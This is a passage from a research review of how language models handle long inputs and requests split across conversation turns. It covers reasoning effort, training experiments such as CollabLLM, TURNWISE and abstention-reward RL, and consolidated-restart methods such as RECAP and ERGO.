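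More reasoning can also stop a model from answering too early, as models often did in the split conversations. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) asked models questions about data and gave them tools to look at it. On one set of 104 questions, GPT-5.4 answered 24% without using a tool when reasoning was off, 8% at medium effort and 3% at high effort. But GPT-5.5 answered 96% of the same questions without using a tool at low effort, and higher effort changed this only a little.

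Reasoning therefore helps some models in some interactions, with gains ranging from almost zero to 39 points. Unlike these tasks, the split requests of Laban and colleagues require the model to revise an answer it has already given. Running those requests on one model at several reasoning-effort settings would directly test whether more reasoning helps with them.

### Counting across a long input

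The most detailed comparison for long inputs comes from *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025). In the artificial half of the test, the model reads a long list of short texts, such as phone messages, each with a date and a user number. It might have to say how many are spam, which users sent most of the spam, or whether spam became more common after a certain date. The messages aren't labeled as spam or not spam, so the model has to classify each one and keep count. A count that is off by one scores 0.75 out of 1, and each additional error of one multiplies the score by 0.75.

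The other half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which actors play Dungeons & Dragons. Fans have recorded every dice roll and spell by hand, so the researchers could ask, for example, how many rolls an episode contains. One episode is about 55,000 tokens long.

Each judgement is easy. Printing the correct label next to every text raised the scores of four models by only 0.8 to 10.9 points, so most of the difficulty lies in picking out the right items and adding them up. At 128,000 tokens, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 62.4 on the lists, and GPT-5 scored 46.4.

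Three pairs of models each consist of an "instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "thinking" version, which reasons first. The table gives their scores on the lists, broken down by length, and on single episodes of the show.

| Model | Lists, 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | One episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, instruct | 29.9 | 28.6 | 25.5 | 21.5 | 23.8 |
| Olmo-3-7B, thinking | 46.4 | 39.2 | 38.1 | 33.3 | 22.4 |
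| Olmo-3.1-32B, instruct | 42.3 | 38.4 | 31.6 | 21.1 | 31.0 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, thinking | 59.0 | 43.8 | 39.1 | 34.5 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 55.8 | 41.3 | 41.4 | 34.4 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.7 |

Thinking helped both Olmo models at every length on the lists and made almost no difference on the show. Qwen's thinking version almost always used up its output limit, which was as high as 256,000 tokens, without giving an answer. Its score of exactly zero is still odd, because the scoring program looked for a usable answer even in unfinished output. DeepSeek-R1 often failed in the same way but scored about 13. The two versions in each pair also had different training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of reasoning.

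GPT-5-nano provides a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI lets users run the same model at low or high reasoning effort. High effort raised its scores on short lists, but it made little difference beyond 64,000 tokens and did slightly worse than low effort at 256,000. Effort also made very little difference on the transcripts of the show.

Bertsch and colleagues suspect that high effort encourages the model to write down a label for every item, which works only while there is room. If each item takes about 70 tokens, a list of 256,000 tokens contains around 3,500 items. Writing a ten-token label for each would take about 35,000 tokens before the model started counting.

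Several models did reach their output limit while still reasoning. At 256,000 tokens, this happened to Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 45%, and each of these cases was scored as zero. DeepSeek-R1 gave no answer in 56.3% of 2,400 sampled attempts, and in about a quarter of them its reasoning included discussion of whether the task was possible at all. Other models declined to answer. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% of the questions at 256,000 tokens, compared with 83% for GPT-5, although it was right more often when it tried.

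Among inputs of the same length, Gemini 3 Pro tended to reason longer on the questions it got wrong. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, since a hard question can lead to both longer reasoning and a wrong answer.

### Shorter reasoning on the same problem

Every item added to these lists gives the model more work to do, whereas *Reasoning Shift* added text unrelated to the problem and measured how much the model reasoned. In one condition, 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays came before the problem. In another, the model had already answered an unrelated problem in the previous turn. Models could use up to 80,000 reasoning tokens, so they rarely ran out. The table gives the accuracy on 400 olympiad-level maths problems, followed by the average number of reasoning tokens.

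| Model | Accuracy: problem alone | After Shakespeare | After an unrelated problem | Tokens: problem alone | After Shakespeare | After an unrelated problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 28,771 | 16,415 | 17,404 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 71.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 | 7,530 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 69.3% | 24,180 | 11,876 | 19,831 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 82.5% | 23,090 | 19,879 | 21,693 |
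| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 72.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 | 30,421 |

When Shakespeare text came before the problem, the five models wrote 14% to 51% fewer reasoning tokens and lost 2.5 to 9.8 points of accuracy. Models that shortened their reasoning more also lost more accuracy, without exception. Accuracy fell further, by 10 to 20 points, when one prompt contained two problems, but the model then had twice as much to do. *Reasoning Shift* highlights drops of 9% to 15%, which match the two-problem condition, not the Shakespeare one.

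An earlier turn did less harm than the plays did for four of the five models, and it didn't shorten Kimi's reasoning. The losses of 0.3 to 7.5 points are far smaller than those in split conversations. The first turn here contains no guess about the second problem, so the smaller losses are further evidence that having more than one turn doesn't by itself explain most of the loss when a request arrives in pieces.

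Shorter reasoning didn't always reduce accuracy. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash reasoned 74% less when the question followed an unrelated problem, yet lost less than one point of accuracy, while gpt-oss-120b lost almost 21 points when the question followed Shakespeare text. In repeated runs of 30 maths problems, Gemma and gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy mainly on the medium and hard ones, because a model can reason less on an easy problem and still get it right.

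Most of the lost reasoning was checking. On easier maths problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer 12% sooner when the problem came after Shakespeare text, but its reasoning after that answer was 36% shorter. To test whether the surrounding text caused this, the researchers took nearly finished reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and had the model write 64 new ones. Without added text, the model ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time. With 16,000 added tokens, it did so 46% of the time and wrote "Wait" half as often. The reasoning up to the cut was the same, so the added text must have made the model stop sooner.

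Whether stopping sooner explains the lost accuracy is less clear. When the researchers made Gemma continue with "Wait, let's check everything again", its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with Shakespeare's plays still in the context, and to 71.8% with the plays removed. Qwen3.5-27B gained less, 0.7 points with the plays and 1.5 without them. Differences this small are uncertain with 400 problems, but they suggest that the irrelevant text also makes checking less effective.

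A training experiment gave clearer evidence that a model can learn to reason at nearly full length despite irrelevant context without recovering all of its accuracy. The researchers trained a version of Olmo-3-7B on problems preceded by irrelevant text or conversation turns. Afterwards, adding 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare barely shortened its reasoning, from 2,869 tokens to 2,806. The added text still lowered its accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 3.1 before the training. With 32,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, the loss rose from 5.4 points before the training to 6.3 after it.

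Asking models for "absolute maximum" effort had mixed results. With Shakespeare's plays in the context, it raised accuracy by 2.7 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 3.9 for Gemma, but lowered it by 2.2 for gpt-oss-120b. The plays still shortened the models' reasoning by about as much as they did without this request.

### Adjusting the model to the text

*Let's (not) just put things in Context* compares reasoning with another way of using the same amount of computation. In its two artificial tasks, models have to find either a one-line bug in 5 to 10,000 lines of real code or the single error, such as a duplicate payment, in a log of 25 to 500 bank transactions. Small Qwen3 models did worse as the text grew. Reasoning helped on short texts but made little difference to their scores on the longest ones.

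The paper's explanation is that attention is diluted for reasoning tokens as well, so writing more of them won't help unless the model finds the faulty line in the process. The tasks don't test this explanation in isolation, because each added transaction also gives the model one more place to check for the error.

The proposed alternative changes the model's weights slightly for each input, a technique called test-time training. Training all the weights on a long text would take a great deal of compute, since one step on 100,000 tokens takes as much as generating about 120,000. The method therefore changes only the weights that produce the queries. The model reads the whole text once and stores the key and value of every token. The method then picks a random stretch of 128 tokens from the text, measures how well the model predicts each next token in it, and adjusts the query weights to improve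 the prediction. After 32 such steps, which together take about as much compute as generating 8,192 thinking tokens, the model answers the question.

For an update that aims to raise the evidence's share of attention, a step of size η changes the query *q* to

$$q + \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{d}}\,(k^* - \mu)$$

where *d* is the dimension of the vectors, *k\** is the key of the evidence and μ is the average of all keys, weighted by the attention they get. The query moves towards the evidence and away from whatever the model was attending to on average. The change is largest when attention is spread thinly, as it often is in long texts.

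This derivation assumes that the evidence token is known during training. The actual method trains only on predicting random stretches of the text, without the question, so the formula doesn't prove that the method will find the right passage. The paper's measurements are better support, since on the two artificial tasks the evidence kept much more of its attention with the updates than without them.

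The method also worked on more realistic tests. It raised Qwen3-4B's average by 12.6 points on parts of LongBench-v2 and by 14.1 points on parts of ZeroScrolls, two collections of tasks on long texts. On questions about long dialogues, the score rose from 30.8 to 43.6. The method generally beat thinking that used the same amount of compute, but on summaries they did about equally well, probably because finding the evidence isn't the main difficulty there. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the limit of 8,192 thinking tokens is low for recent reasoning models, so the comparison may understate how well thinking works.

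### Comparing models and comparing settings

These results conflict less with ATLAS than they first appear to. Most reasoning models in ATLAS lost a smaller share of their score on longer inputs than other models did, but within a single model, reasoning raised the scores without reliably slowing the decline.

The Olmo pairs fit this pattern. Between 8,000 and 64,000 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model kept 72% of its score with or without thinking. The larger model kept 58% with thinking and 50% without, though its advantage from thinking fell and then rose as the context grew. GPT-5-nano's advantage from high reasoning effort disappeared.

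There seem to be at least two reasons why extra reasoning can stop helping. If the added text gives the model more work to do, as in Oolong, the model writes more and may reach its limit before it finishes. The model writes less and checks its work less when the added text is irrelevant, as in *Reasoning Shift*. A higher effort setting can make the first problem worse and may not be enough to fix the second.

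Reasoning may be more effective against position bias. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) gave Qwen models conflicting instructions. With thinking on, the advantage of the first line within a message shrank in 10 of 12 models. The runs with and without thinking also used different sampling settings, so thinking may not account for all of the reduction.

Even experiments within one model are hard to compare, because companies define effort differently. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) points out that some companies let users cap reasoning tokens, while others offer only levels such as low and high. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 wrote an average of only 84 reasoning tokens on that study's moral questions. A result for "high effort" therefore means little unless the researchers also report how many tokens the model wrote.

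## Training experiments and what they show about causes

The mathematical theories explain the U-shaped curve by the transformer's design, but a model's behavior also depends on its training text and the replies its developers rewarded. Researchers can study these influences by changing the training while keeping the architecture the same.

### Distances that models rarely see

In *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?*, An, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began by counting how often each distance between two tokens occurs in training text. A text of *L* tokens contains *L* − *i* pairs of tokens that are *i* positions apart. In a text of 2,048 tokens, 2,047 pairs are adjacent, but only one pair is 2,047 positions apart. If every training text had this length, a quarter of all pairs would be at least 1,024 positions apart, and about 6% would be at least 1,536 apart. Many documents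 are shorter, which makes long distances even rarer. In SlimPajama, a public collection of training text, these two shares were below 20% and 5%.

The researchers then trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, one with a context window of about 2,000 tokens and one with about 4,000. At regular intervals during training, they hid four six-digit numbers in texts of increasing length and recorded the longest text in which each model could still find at least two. The model with the larger window could handle 1,400 tokens after training on 400 billion tokens, while the other needed about a trillion tokens of training to do the same. But both could handle 1,280 tokens once their training had included about 100 billion pairs of tokens that far apart.

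A larger window also gives a model more examples in which something far back matters, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the distances from that of the examples. A method called STRING comes closer because it renumbers the distances without changing the text or the weights. With a context of 128,000 tokens, it subtracts about 43,000 from every distance above 43,000, then adds 128 so that the tokens that are actually nearby stay closest. The model then treats a token 100,000 positions back as if it were about 57,000 back, a distance it saw more often in training.

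Renumbering raised the average score of seven models on the four-number test from 67.8% to 85.7% without any further training. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, it raised Qwen2-72B's score from 53.7% to 84.6%. Renumbering probably couldn't have helped this much if the models had never learned to use distant text. Llama-3.1-8B gained much less, rising from 77.0% to 80.0% on RULER and barely improving on the tasks that involve counting words.

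*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives a bound for the same idea, showing that training can change the attention between two positions at most in proportion to how often that pair contributes to the training signal. The bound probably overstates the problem, because the same weights produce the queries and keys at every distance, so training on nearby tokens also changes how distant ones interact.

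Rare distances can't explain a U-shaped curve. When the question is at the end, the start of the document is furthest from it, and An and colleagues found that most failures of 13 open models were in the first third. Yet in 2023 GPT-3.5-Turbo did best when the answer was in the first passage, so something else must improve accuracy at the start.

### Models trained to memorise lists

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, produced a U-shaped curve by choosing what models had to remember. They trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model from scratch on lists of 64 random nouns, using two tasks from research on human memory. In "free recall", the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. In "running span", it had to repeat only the last one to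 seven nouns, so the last noun was part of every answer and the seventh from the end was part of only one in seven.

All three models learned free recall almost perfectly. They favoured the start of the list only in the order of their answers, which usually began with the first noun. Training on running span improved recall towards the end of the list. When the researchers trained GPT-2 on both tasks at once, its accuracy on the full list became U-shaped. They got similar results with a task closer to ordinary text prediction, in which the model had to continue a short excerpt from a list of symbols.

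The Llama model remained almost perfect at every position even after training on both tasks, although it started its answers from both ends of the list. Mixed demands therefore don't make every model lose accuracy in the middle. The larger model may have had enough capacity for both tasks.

Architecture also affected the results. In free recall, GPT-2 and a recurrent network, which reads a list item by item, both favoured the start of the list, even though the task doesn't reward this. T5, whose encoder can use context from both directions, was equally likely to start recalling from any position. The researchers also disrupted the layers of GPT-2 that put most of their attention on the first token. On the combined task, GPT-2 then recalled less of the list overall and its recall no longer followed the U shape, but its performance on running span hardly changed.

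These results and Chowdhury's finding that the U-shape exists before any training could both be right, despite their apparent conflict. Chowdhury measured how strongly each token influences the output, while Salvatore and colleagues measured what a trained model could recall. The architecture may give the model an initial preference for certain positions, and training may then determine how much of that preference remains. Training on running span concentrated recall at the end of the input, and the Llama model learned to recall items from every position.

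This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't show that it holds for large models. Nobody chose the memory demands of ordinary training text, and a list of 64 nouns is weak evidence of what they are. Both kinds of memory might well help a model predict real text, since the next word usually depends on the last few sentences but sometimes on a name from the first page.

### Rewarding one reply at a time

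After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with ratings of its replies. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that rating each reply by itself encourages models to answer too early. A clarifying question gets a low rating if the rating ignores the better answer the question makes possible later.

In one example, a user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately gives code that also converts the text to lowercase and removes common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Another reply asks about the details first. A language model that scores helpfulness rates the code higher. A score based only on solving the task gives both replies zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no solution.

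Wu and colleagues therefore had a simulated user continue the conversation for a few turns and rated each reply by the average outcome:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t_{\text{future}} \mid g)\right]$$

Here *m_j* is the reply in turn *j*, *t*₁:*_j* is the conversation up to and including that reply, *t*_future is the simulated continuation and *g* is the user's goal. The function *R*\* adds the task score to a rating of how engaging the conversation is, then subtracts a penalty for length. When the simulation runs for two or three more turns, the clarifying question scores much higher than the code.

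In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B was trained to help write documents, using either a reward that included simulated future turns or rewards for the immediate reply alone. One of the immediate rewards had the same components as the first reward, but without the simulated turns. The models trained with one to three future turns wrote better documents, used fewer tokens and got higher ratings for engagement than those trained on immediate rewards. This is good evidence that rewarding each reply separately makes a model worse in conversation than it could be.

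But the improvement on the tasks themselves was small. Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 18.5% over the original model when a prompt encouraged it to ask questions. The share of problems solved rose from 11.0% to 13.0% in coding and from 12.5% to 16.5% in maths. In a study with 201 people, who each wrote a document with one of three assistants, the training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%.

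The trained model also asked more unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3% before training, but also on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. Some people in the writing study complained that it asked for information they had already given.

### Replies that get worse without missing information

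In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) tested whether earlier turns lower the quality of a reply even when the last message contains everything the model needs. They took instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test of chat replies, and added up to seven related questions before each one, with answers written by GPT-4. The model answered the final instruction both with and without these earlier turns, and GPT-4.1 judged which reply was better. If a model does equally well in both cases, its reply with the earlier turns should win about 50% of the comparisons.

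| Model | Win rate of its reply in conversation |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 40.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 38.9% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 34.0% |

No conversation was longer than about 4,700 tokens, so a long context is unlikely to explain the losses. Guessing at missing details can't explain them either, because every message was complete. But a win rate doesn't show how much worse a reply is, and it may partly reflect a preference for longer replies. Graf and colleagues also compared each model with GPT-4's single-prompt replies, using a score that corrects for reply length. GPT-4.1 scored almost as well with the earlier turns as without them (82.5% against 83.4%), while GPT-5 Chat dropped from 88.5% without them to 83.5% with them.

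The researchers then added synthetic conversations to the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its chat training had used mostly single exchanges. They took real user prompts, had GPT-4.1 write related questions or paraphrases to go before them, and had GPT-4.1 and other models write the replies. The larger dataset in the table also included conversations in which a language model wrote both sides.

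Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate example replies, and preference tuning teaches it to favour the better of two replies. The table also shows scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and MMLU, which consists of exam questions.

| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Win rate against itself | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fine-tuning | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| With 10,000 added conversations | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
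| Preference tuning on single exchanges | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| With 20,000 added conversations | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

Fine-tuning on conversations raised the score the most, by 12.8 points, but lowered each of the other two scores by about five points. Preference tuning raised it by 9.2 points with almost no loss on the other two, but the model still scored below 50% with either method.

### A model that teaches itself

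In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to handle the split requests used by Laban and colleagues. They reasoned that a model that can solve a problem in the single-prompt CONCAT setting already has the skill it needs, so its own answers from that setting can be used to train it.

Each model's training conversations use school maths problems that have been split into parts and don't appear in the test. When a detail is missing, the example reply says so or asks for it. Once the user has stated everything, the reply is a correct solution that the same model wrote in CONCAT. Fine-tuning on these conversations teaches the model to wait for all the details before solving the problem.

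The next stage has a teacher and a student. The teacher is the original model, which reads all the pieces in one prompt and writes a solution. The student is the fine-tuned model, which receives the pieces one at a time and writes its own replies along the way. At the end of this conversation, the student reads the teacher's solution token by token. At every token, the teacher and the student each have a set of probabilities for what comes next, *p* and *q*, and the training makes the student's more like the teacher's. It measures the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

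$$D(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}, \qquad m_k = \frac{p_k + q_k}{2}$$

The sums run over every token *k* in the vocabulary. *D* is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal, and training reduces its average over the whole solution. Before the solution begins, the user has given the student all the information the teacher has. The student therefore learns to answer after a conversation as the original model would after a single prompt, without learning new facts about the problem.

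The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 103 maths problems, each run ten times.

| Model | CONCAT, before | SHARDED, before | SHARDED, after | CONCAT, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 82.6 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 88.0 |

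Before training, the models lost 31% to 37% of their CONCAT score in split conversations. After training, they reached 92% to 100% of their original CONCAT score in those conversations, but the smallest model's score on single prompts fell by 7.6 points. The other four models' single-prompt scores changed by at most 4.4 points, which could be chance.

For Llama-3.1-8B, learning to wait raised the score from 44.7% to 55.6%, and the second stage raised it to 71.7%. When the model read prepared replies in that stage instead of writing its own, the score reached only 60.0%. Guessing too early therefore seems to be only part of the problem, since the model also had to learn to answer well after a conversation that contained its own replies.

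Before training, some models failed because they waited too long to answer. Llama-3.1-8B still gave no answer in 22.2% of conversations after the user had revealed everything, and training reduced this to 3.3%. Qwen2.5-7B gave no answer in only 5.0% of conversations before training, far too few to explain its loss of 26 points.

Telling the models to wait didn't work reliably. A system prompt that forbade them to assume missing values lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score to 31.3% but raised Phi-4's to 67.9%. Having GPT-4o-mini decide when the assistant could answer lowered all five models' scores.

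The researchers also adapted the trained models to the database and actions tasks. They used 96 to 201 examples for database queries and 45 to 67 for actions, and trained only on the final answers. Phi-4's score on split database tasks rose from 38.5% to 82.2%, close to its original 85.0% in CONCAT. This makes it less likely that unclear explanations from the simulated user cause models' poor results on split database tasks. On actions, Phi-4 rose from 29.9% to 89.0%, well above its original 67.3% in CONCAT. Part of that gain comes from learning the strict output format, which the original model often got wrong.

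The simulated user in these tests is cooperative. In a small check with 20 problems, the user gave false numbers and corrected them later, and the trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 69.5%, compared with 71.0% otherwise. The small drop is encouraging, but real users can also change their goal or never mention a detail.

### Rewards for not answering

In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. They started with whole maths and coding problems and split them into more pieces only when the model was doing well enough. In most conversations, the model received all the pieces and earned a reward for a correct final answer. In the rest, the researchers withheld some pieces and rewarded the model for writing "Abstain".

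After Qwen3-8B was trained on conversations, 10% of which had pieces missing, its SHARDED score rose from 62.6% to 75.1% of its CONCAT score, averaged over four tasks. It also recognised 73.4% of the unsolvable requests, up from 33.5%. Its accuracy on split database tasks rose from 46.1% to 63.2%, although the training included no database queries. It gained less than 4 points on actions, which were also absent from the training.

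The next table shows what happened to the smaller Qwen3-1.7B when the researchers changed the share of conversations with missing pieces.

| Share with missing pieces | SHARDED as a share of CONCAT | Unsolvable requests recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
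| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Abstaining is much easier to learn than solving a problem. When half of the conversations rewarded abstaining, the model recognised nearly all unsolvable requests but also stopped solving many solvable ones. In those cases, a user would be asked for more information after already supplying all of it. The best share depends on how often requests are incomplete, so the 10% that worked in this experiment may be wrong for a chatbot with a different mix of users.

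### From cure to cause

Chen and colleagues trained the models without changing their architecture, so the architecture didn't make the models' earlier failures in conversation inevitable. The results also contradict the claim in *Intent Mismatch* that better training alone can't close the gap, at least for tasks in which the user eventually states every requirement.

However, if further training fixes the problem, that doesn't prove that the original training contained too few conversations. A model might answer before it has enough information because the people who rated its replies preferred complete answers. Training it on examples of waiting for more information would correct that habit even if it had already been trained on millions of conversations. The same examples would also help if the habit came from the web pages and books used before any chat training.

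The Olmo 3 experiment fits the missing-data explanation better than most experiments do, because the model's original chat training data is public and consisted mainly of single exchanges. But the added conversations differed from that data in more than the number of turns. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 32B wrote the replies, and fine-tuning on these conversations also changed the model's knowledge and its ability to follow instructions.

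Training that produces a failure is stronger evidence about its cause than training that removes one. Salvatore and colleagues produced a U-shaped curve in GPT-2 by combining two memory tasks, neither of which produced it alone. The 0% row in the last table is a weaker example from conversations. That model was rewarded only for correct final answers, and its recognition of unsolvable requests fell from 23.0% to 17.4%. This supports the idea that rewarding only answers encourages guessing, but the change is small and comes from a single model with 1.7 billion parameters. The model also got better at split requests overall, so guessing can't explain the whole gap.

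## Trials of restarting with a consolidated request

Someone whose conversation has gone wrong can change the model's next input. In the pastry chat, the user could have corrected the model by pointing out that Andrew baked no croissants, or repeated all the facts in one message at the end of the same chat. They could also have opened a new chat and either sent the same six messages again or put everything in one prompt. The last option is called a consolidated restart.

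When a user corrects the model or repeats something in the same chat, the model still reads its old replies. A new chat removes those replies, but the model has all the facts before its first reply only if the user consolidates them into one opening prompt.

### Repeating the requirements in the old chat

Laban and colleagues tested two kinds of repetition on their code, database, maths and actions tasks, with ten runs per instruction. In RECAP, the user adds one message to the end of a split conversation, telling the model that its earlier answers were wrong, listing everything the user has said and asking for another try. In SNOWBALL, the user repeats all the earlier pieces in every message before adding the next one. The table gives average scores over the four tasks.

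| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| SHARDED | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| SNOWBALL | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| RECAP | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| CONCAT | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| FULL | 86.8 | 93.0 |

RECAP recovered 44% of GPT-4o-mini's loss between FULL and SHARDED and 52% of GPT-4o's. SNOWBALL recovered 31% and 18%. (Laban and colleagues put SNOWBALL's recovery at 15–20%, which fits only GPT-4o.)

In both conditions, the last message contains the whole request and stands at the end of a short context, so missing details and bad positioning can't explain why the models scored 14 to 26 points lower than in CONCAT. The context also contains the user's earlier messages and the model's replies, including its wrong answers.

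Comparing RECAP with a fresh CONCAT prompt gives a rough estimate of how much harm the old transcript does. GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of the split conversations. If the best attempt still counts in RECAP, the extra message fixed 43% of these failures (17.5 percentage points). GPT-4o succeeded in 90.9% of CONCAT runs, but a new chat would fix a smaller share of the failed conversations because they include the hardest instructions. Even if every CONCAT failure fell on an instruction that had also failed in conversation, a fresh CONCAT prompt would fix at least 78% of the failures. For GPT-4o-mini, RECAP fixed 32%, and a fresh prompt would fix at least 69%.

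*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) tested the role of the model's replies more directly. It took finished split conversations and had GPT-5-mini regenerate only the last reply. On code, the model got 15.8% right with the full history. The paper also tested deleting all the model's earlier messages while keeping the user's. Its own restart method reached 64.4% and closed at most 84% of the gap between full history and deletion, so deletion must have scored at least 73%. The user's messages were the same in both conditions, so the model's own replies must have caused most of these failures. The paper chose difficult cases for this test, and the gain on ordinary conversations is probably smaller.

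RECAP is hard to use in practice because its message has to come after the last requirement, and in a real chat nobody knows which requirement is last until the conversation is over. Software could apply SNOWBALL from the start, but it improved results less. Repetition can help more when the model searches for documents, because it also improves the search query. RECAP recovered 92% to 123% of the loss for three of the seven search methods that Handa and Azad tested, and 7% to 39% for the other four.

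An advance warning in the system prompt is easy to add, but the one Laban and colleagues gave GPT-4o raised its average score by only about one point. Its score rose from 61.3 to 68.0 on code, by 2.9 points on database queries and by 0.8 on maths, but fell from 65.0 to 59.0 on actions.

### Trying again

Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when one has gone wrong. Suppose that conversations in which the request is spread over several turns succeed 60% of the time, which is close to GPT-4o's rate in SHARDED, and that runs are independent. The chance that two conversations both fail is then 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 84%.

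The user still has to recognise the right answer. In 48% of cases, one of the two conversations succeeds and the other fails. The disagreement is at least a warning, but a user who picks between the two at random is right only 60% of the time overall, the same as with a single try. A single try with a consolidated prompt that succeeds 90% of the time, about GPT-4o's rate in CONCAT, is more reliable and doesn't require the user to choose between answers.

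Even the 84% is usually too high, because some requests are harder than others. If *p* is the chance of success on a particular request, the average chance that at least one of two tries succeeds is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^2\right] = 1 - (1-\bar p)^2 - \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

where *p̄* is the average of *p*. The more the requests differ in difficulty, the less a second try adds. The table applies this to the imaginary sets of ten instructions that Laban and colleagues used to explain unreliability, after a set in which all instructions are equally hard.

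| Chance of success on ten instructions | One try | Two tries |
|---|---|---|
| 60% on all ten | 60% | 84% |
| 60% on three, 70% on six, 0% on one | 60% | 80% |
| 100% on three, 60% on five, 0% on two | 60% | 72% |
| 100% on six, 0% on four | 60% | 60% |

Real models are unlikely to resemble the last row, since repeated runs of the same split instruction often gave very different scores. But runs can also fail together for other reasons. If one of the user's messages is easy to misread, the model may misread it the same way when it is sent again. A second attempt in the old chat isn't independent, because the model reads the failed attempt first.

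In programming, automatic tests can detect failures so that the user doesn't have to. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) describes a system that runs the tests for earlier requirements after each turn and rejects new code that fails any of them. The system then sends the model the number of failed tests, the current requirement and the last code that passed. The model gets one retry per turn, starting from that code instead of from nothing. The paper also describes its own version of SNOWBALL, which puts a short summary of each earlier change before the next request. No model writes these summaries during the conversation, which removes one source of error.

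### Restarts triggered by uncertainty

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automated the consolidated restart. Their system watches for signs that the model has become less certain. For each token in a reply, it computes the entropy of the model's probabilities for that token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln P(v)$$

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model gives one token all the probability and 0.69 when it splits the probability evenly between two. The system averages the entropy over the reply and restarts the conversation if the average has risen by more than a set threshold since the previous reply. The model then rewrites all the user's messages so far as one prompt. A new instance of the model answers that prompt without seeing the old chat, and the conversation continues from there.

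They tested the system on the split instructions from Laban and colleagues. The table gives averages of the published scores over the same four tasks as before.

| Model | SHARDED | With automatic restarts | CONCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.6 | 60.5 | 53.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 84.3 | 84.4 |
| Phi-4 | 39.7 | 67.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | 88.5 | 90.9 |

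With restarts, every model recovered most or all of its lost performance, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored well above their RECAP results. The restarted chat and the RECAP message both contain all the user's requirements in one place, so the gap in scores is further evidence that the old replies lower performance.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Khalid and colleagues ran only the restarts, on samples of 100 questions, and took the SHARDED and CONCAT scores from the earlier study. They also kept the scoring that counts the best of several attempts. This may help explain why Llama scored 52.0% on code with restarts and only 21.2% in CONCAT, although the rewritten prompts may also have been clearer. Their claim that restarts often beat a single complete prompt therefore needs a test in which both get the same number of attempts.

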